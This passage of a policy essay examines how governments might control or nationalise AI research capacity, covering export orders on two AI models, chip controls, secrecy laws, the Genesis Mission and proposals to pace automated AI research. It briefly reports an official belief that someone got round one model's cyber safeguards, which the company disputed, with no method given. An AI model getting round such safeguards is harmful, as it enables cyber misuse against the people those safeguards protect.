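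A rich country that is afraid of losing a war could afford such a budget, which would be slightly smaller than the Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing. But selling to customers brings in training data as well as money. As jhallard explains, millions of users supply corrections and unusual requests that companies use to train their next models. A secret government laboratory would have far fewer users.

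Investors might leave well before a takeover. According to jhallard, frontier companies are worth about 25 times their yearly revenue and have committed to buying billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power, on the assumption that they can keep raising money. If investors fear that the government will seize a company's technology, the company may be unable to pay for that computing power, and the government would then have to rescue it.

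In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the companies after investors have withdrawn. There would then be little private funding left to frighten away. They are concerned with the public interest rather than military power, but a defence ministry could use the same reasoning, since research can be very valuable to an army without ever making a profit.

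### Running a laboratory without its staff

The last objection is that a government could seize a laboratory's chips and model weights but could not force its researchers to do good work. The economist Tyler Cowen raised it in June 2026, just after the American government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had helped create those models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

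Cowen wrote that the government could not nationalise the AI companies and then run them effectively (Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*). He added that the order would make it much harder to recruit foreigners, who make up a significant share of the companies' best staff. Cowen sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board (Cowen, in *A Dangerous Turn in AI*). The AI commentator Andrew Curran replied that a government could use automated researchers to run a seized laboratory without its staff.

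Cowen's view fits how these companies work today. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of one, describes model development as a process with no fixed recipe, in which a few people's judgement can determine whether a model is leading or mediocre. Many of those people are already rich, can easily move to a competitor and care a lot about how others use their work. Meta hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up when jhallard wrote. Some Google employees were furious when the company signed a deal with the Pentagon, as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported, even though the deal took nothing away from them.

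jhallard imagines what might happen if the government forced a company to remove a model's refusals to do military work. The company complies, but the job takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month, and others have to take over systems they don't fully understand. Investors and customers start to leave. The government eventually controls the company, but by then its models are no longer among the best.

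Curran's reply depends on how well AI can replace the people who leave. The bottleneck formula from earlier gives a rough estimate. Suppose a laboratory's output depends equally on its staff and its AI researchers, and 80% of the staff walk out. The table shows how much output the laboratory loses if they leave now, and if they leave after its amount of AI research has grown tenfold.

| Elasticity of substitution between staff and AI | Loss with present AI | Loss with ten times the AI research |
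|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 61% | 72% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2.58 | 46% | 19% |

If AI can easily replace staff, more AI makes the government less dependent on them, as Curran expects. But if the elasticity of substitution between AI and staff is below 1, more AI means that research is limited more by the work staff still do, so a walkout does more damage. Partly automated research could therefore strengthen the staff's position for a while, even if fully automated research would eventually eliminate it. Nobody has measured this elasticity for a frontier laboratory.

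Hiring offers indirect evidence that AI companies still need human researchers. In an extract published in Marginal Revolution's *Monday assorted links* in November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas calculate that while the pace of AI progress measured by METR nearly doubled, the technical workforce behind it grew 3.1-fold and research spending 6.2-fold. A company that could already do without its researchers would have little reason to hire so many more. They caution that the figures do not establish cause, and some of the new staff may mainly supervise AI or build products.

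Even jhallard accepts that the staff's power may not last. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If it came to depend on 15 executives and a largely automated research process, it would look much more like an ordinary defence contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. jhallard suggests that a patient government might do best to wait until the researchers matter less.

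Waiting is also dangerous, because automation would help a thief as much as a government. Today, a rival that stole a frontier model would still lack the people who know how to build its successor. If AI systems could do that work, the rival might need only the stolen weights and enough chips.

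## The means by which states control research capacity

The American government controls some of the things that research needs, such as secret knowledge, foreign staff and chips, but no American law requires a company to get permission before it lets AI do research. Each control has its own legal basis, and few began as attempts to control research capacity.

### Secret knowledge

The strictest American secrecy law covers nuclear science. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines *restricted data* as information about designing or making nuclear weapons, producing the uranium and plutonium they need, or using those materials to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment it is created, as it was under the 1946 law. In 2001, the Department of Energy decided that parts of a laser process for enriching uranium were restricted data, although a private Australian company, Silex, had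 developed the process for the civilian market.

If an AI model in a commercial data centre designed a better nuclear weapon, the design would probably be restricted data as soon as the model produced it. But the law would cover only the design, so the company could keep the model and use it for battery research.

The government has also had trouble enforcing the law against people who use public information. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland, who had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from open sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped its case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

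Secrecy also fails when someone else makes the same discovery. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and told nobody outside government. American academics published their own version in 1976. Pruet and colleagues warn that a good enough AI could expose weapons secrets in the same way, without espionage.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every field of technology, but in practice only inventions that somebody tries to patent. Defence agencies review applications on sensitive subjects. If they conclude that publication might harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, many of them on inventions the government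 had paid for.

Reviewers have checked many technologies other than weapons. Under a 1971 list, they had to check solar cells with an efficiency above 20%, which would have been as useful on rooftops as on spy satellites. In 1978, the government ordered the computer scientist George Davida to keep an encryption device secret, but withdrew the order within months, after academics protested.

An AI company can avoid this law by not applying for patents. Most already keep their training methods as trade secrets, so an order not to publish would change little. It also would not stop them from using the methods.

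The United States leaves most other research open by default under National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which Reagan issued in 1985. The directive leaves *fundamental research* unrestricted unless the government classifies it or a statute restricts it. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research, industrial development and product design.

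The directive therefore protects a university chemist who uses AI and publishes the results far better than it protects a company that keeps its best methods to itself. As more of the leading AI research moves into companies that don't publish it, the directive protects less of that research.

### Foreign staff

Export law can restrict what American researchers share with foreigners even when nothing leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. This *deemed-export rule* does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. A chipmaker may need a licence before a Chinese engineer can work on an advanced manufacturing process, but the same engineer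 could do fundamental research at a university without one.

The rule comes closer to controlling research capacity than a secrecy order does, because it limits who can do the work. But it applies only to technology that the government has placed under export controls, and until June 2026 the government had never applied those controls to the use of an AI model.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The order that Cowen criticised reached Anthropic in a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside the United States too, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

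The reported reason was hacking. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic had built Fable on Mythos and added safeguards to block its most dangerous cyber abilities. Officials believed somebody had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Nobody in government publicly cited the models' ability to discover materials, design weapons or help build their successors.

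The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department fairly regularly sends these letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter applied to every foreigner in the world. It also needed no approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that no such review had taken place.

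Lawyers doubted that export law covered so much. The letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreign person (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The letter also treated a person's use of a model over the internet as an export of the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using cloud software did not count as exporting it, provided that no technology or source code was transferred.

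The Harvard Law Review essay compares a model with an ordinary program. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct some of its source code. A user who gets answers from Fable sees even less of how the model works. The department could best reply that foreign developers can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

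On 26 June, the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. On 30 June, it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity work but also sent some routine coding to an older model, and said it would give the government access to future models before release (Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

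Some observers suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic for their earlier dispute over military uses. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, told his followers he did not know whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Either motive would make the case weak evidence for the forecast that states will guard research capacity because national power depends on it.

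The case is much stronger evidence of legal reach. For two weeks, a foreign chemist needed the US government's permission to ask either model about a catalyst. The weights never left the United States, so the order controlled access to the models' abilities rather than possession of the weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) draws this distinction. It is important for automated research because a rival laboratory could benefit from a model that plans its experiments without holding the weights itself.

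The order also put pressure on developers to take part in a voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June had invited them to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they declined.

### Chips

Chips are easier to control than knowledge because somebody has to manufacture and ship them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration revised these restrictions and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025)).

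Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and not enforce this rule, which makes some model weights a controlled asset. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the rule remains legally in effect, though many accounts treat it as gone.

The US has since both tightened and loosened its controls on chip sales to China. In January 2026, officials began to review licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Between December 2025 and May 2026, they approved the sale to China of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI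 Chips for China* (2026).

That is more than a sixth of the AI chips that Pruet and colleagues estimated for the whole United States. The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia has said it stopped sending H200s to China. But the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. A government that believed research capacity decides wars would probably not approve those sales unless it thought they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

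Chinese companies could also rent chips. A company headquartered in China already needed an American licence to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)), but it could pay for time on chips owned by a data centre in Malaysia. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that remote access could add at least 60% to China's computing power in 2026. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS explicit power over such access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026)).

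Since 19 November, a rule made under the administration's existing powers has required a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies there (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Because the licence covers the chip itself, the government does not have to argue that renting it out is an export.

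The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

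The rule's stated purpose fits the forecast better than the June order did. The government wants to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced AI models on American chips, according to text quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. This comes close to restricting research capacity for its own sake. But the same chips can train a shopping assistant, so the rule holds back ordinary commerce along with research.

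### Measuring a country's AI output

To judge whether chip controls work, a government would need to know how much AI a rival can run. Pruet and colleagues propose a measure called "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. In its simplest form,

national output = chips in use × output per chip

Suppose a country has 2 million chips in use, each producing 500 tokens (short pieces of text) a second from a model good enough for research. Together they produce a billion tokens a second. If the country's engineers make the model twice as efficient, the same chips will produce 2 billion, and a customs officer who counts chips will not detect the increase.

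The result depends heavily on the quality standard chosen. China's output might be zero if only the latest American models meet it, but could be enormous if slightly older models count. Calculating the result would also require figures that companies consider confidential, and a rival would have no reason to supply its own.

The measure also does not capture the value of the output. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times the computing power of its adversary would make discoveries decisively faster. If experiments limit the pace of discovery, the advantage could be much smaller than tenfold.

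### The Genesis Mission

A government can build research capacity as well as restrict it. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, *Executive Order 14363* (2025)). The order directed the Department of Energy to connect supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories in one platform, where the agents would test hypotheses and automate research. The priority fields include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials, quantum information and semiconductors. Outside users must pass vetting and comply with classification and export rules.

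The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, or about 7% growth a year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025)). This is much less than the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine. It would still reverse a long decline, since figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that American research productivity has halved every 13 or 14 years. The department did not say in its announcement how it would measure success.

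By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026)). That is about 4% of one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's share of today's American economy. The total had reached 297 projects by October, when the Department of Energy announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million. The funded projects include a simulation of a fusion device, a way to extract rare earths, and microchips that can survive radiation and extreme cold, which would suit both military and scientific satellites (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026)).

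Two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, lead 13 projects in the Genesis Mission, in fields such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath (2026), *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). These fields are largely civilian, but the Department of Energy also plans to use AI to keep the nuclear stockpile reliable and to develop materials for defence. The head of its weapons agency expects the work to strengthen American deterrents.

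Of the American measures, this programme has the motive closest to what the argument predicts. Its founding order treats faster science as a source of prosperity, security and "global strategic leadership". But the programme restricts almost nobody. The government decides which problems to fund and who may use its platform, while companies outside the programme carry on as before.

Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, calls the mission a geopolitical decision more than a scientific one. In *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), he objects that its priorities and timetable are based on national security and industrial competition rather than set by scientists. He also fears that institutions will train fewer doctoral students once AI can do their work in hours, leaving too few experts to notice when the AI is wrong. If he is right, a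 programme meant to increase research capacity could eventually reduce human expertise.

The Genesis Mission's funding has also drawn complaints. After the mission's first year, its leader, Darío Gil, rejected reports that his office was diverting funds to it from other research (Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### The pace of automated AI research

Some recent proposals address automated research directly, at least where AI is improving AI. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 had signed the request, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

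The institute then examined the letter's claims. It found evidence that companies were rapidly automating AI research, but much less evidence of how far this would speed up AI progress. The case that automation would be dangerous, and that pacing was the answer, relied more on qualitative argument. In its report, the institute also complained that "pacing" could mean almost anything.

IFP suggests a conditional version, in which the government would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading the AI it already had. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

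Most of the institute's 23 recommendations prepare for that decision without making it. They include company disclosures, at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. Such verification could help an inspector tell drug design from missile design, though nobody has yet shown that it works at that level of detail. Several other recommendations would extend the American lead through tighter chip controls and better protection for model weights. These are meant to gain time for managing the risks, so they serve both safety and national advantage.

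Amodei proposed firmer rules in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If it produced such a model every six months, it would be without its best research tool for a third to a half of the time.

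Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic could gain if smaller competitors struggled to pay for audits and tests. The waiting period is harder to explain that way, since it would most burden the company with the strongest model.

The companies' commitments so far are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, according to Reuters. Auditors may learn a good deal about how these companies use AI in research, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop that use.

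### China

China's policy of civil-military fusion encourages civilian companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, staff and equipment. It became a national strategy under Xi Jinping in the mid-2010s. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) cites a study of thousands of AI-related Chinese military contracts, in which nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. The group was lobbying for tighter controls, and a count of suppliers does not show who did the most important work. But if the finding is roughly right, the Chinese military can draw on civilian research without the state owning the companies that do it.

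American chip rules cover every company headquartered in China, partly because a ban on sales to known defence contractors would miss most of the Chinese army's AI suppliers.

China's science ministry and main public research fund launched a programme for AI in science in 2023. In its "AI Plus" plan of 2025, the State Council put science and technology first among the fields where it wanted wider use of AI. Like the Genesis Mission, these initiatives set priorities and provide support but leave most companies free to do other research.

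The Chinese state has also put informal pressure on people. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. The United States addresses the same concern through its deemed-export rule, which requires a licence, while China can often achieve its aim through advice.

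The American and Chinese governments are arguing over *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The Next Web reported that in September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique.

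It is unclear how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If it has a large effect, the case for relying on chip controls and guarded weights is weaker, because a developer could acquire some of a model's research ability by asking it questions. To stop this, an AI company would have to know who all its users were and what they were doing with the answers, but in June Anthropic could not even sort its users by nationality at short notice.

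### From monitoring to ownership

The table lists each measure by the strongest power it gives the state, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Measure | Degree of control | What it covers | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 | None, unless the work is classified | Research that scientists publish | Keeping science open |
| National Inference Compute (proposed) | Monitoring | A country's total AI output | Understanding the balance of power |
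| White House accord | Monitoring, by voluntary audit | Safety controls inside AI companies | Safety |
| Pacing as IFP defines it (proposed) | Monitoring, then incentives | Dangerous kinds of automated AI research | Safety |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Licensing of publication | Inventions in patent applications | National security |
| Restricted data | Licensing | Nuclear knowledge | Protecting nuclear secrets |
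| Deemed-export rule | Licensing | Foreigners' access to controlled technology | Keeping technology from other countries |
| Order of 12 June 2026 (withdrawn) | Licensing | Foreign use of two models | Cyber misuse |
| Chip controls | Licensing | Advanced chips for China and some other countries | Limiting advanced AI in rival countries |
| Amodei's plan (proposed) | Licensing | Training and automated research at frontier companies | Safety |
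| Civil-military fusion | Directing work | Chinese companies and universities | Military and economic strength |
| Genesis Mission | Directing work, partly in state-owned laboratories | Government-funded research | Military and economic strength |

The American government has owned Los Alamos and other national laboratories for decades, so the Genesis Mission did not bring any private research under state ownership. None of the other measures involves ownership.

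States most often control research capacity by licensing it, but current licences mostly concern foreigners, exports or nuclear secrets. An American company that uses American staff and chips in its own data centre can double the amount of research its AI does without government permission. Amodei's plan would change that for the most capable models, because he thinks the research might be dangerous whichever country does it.
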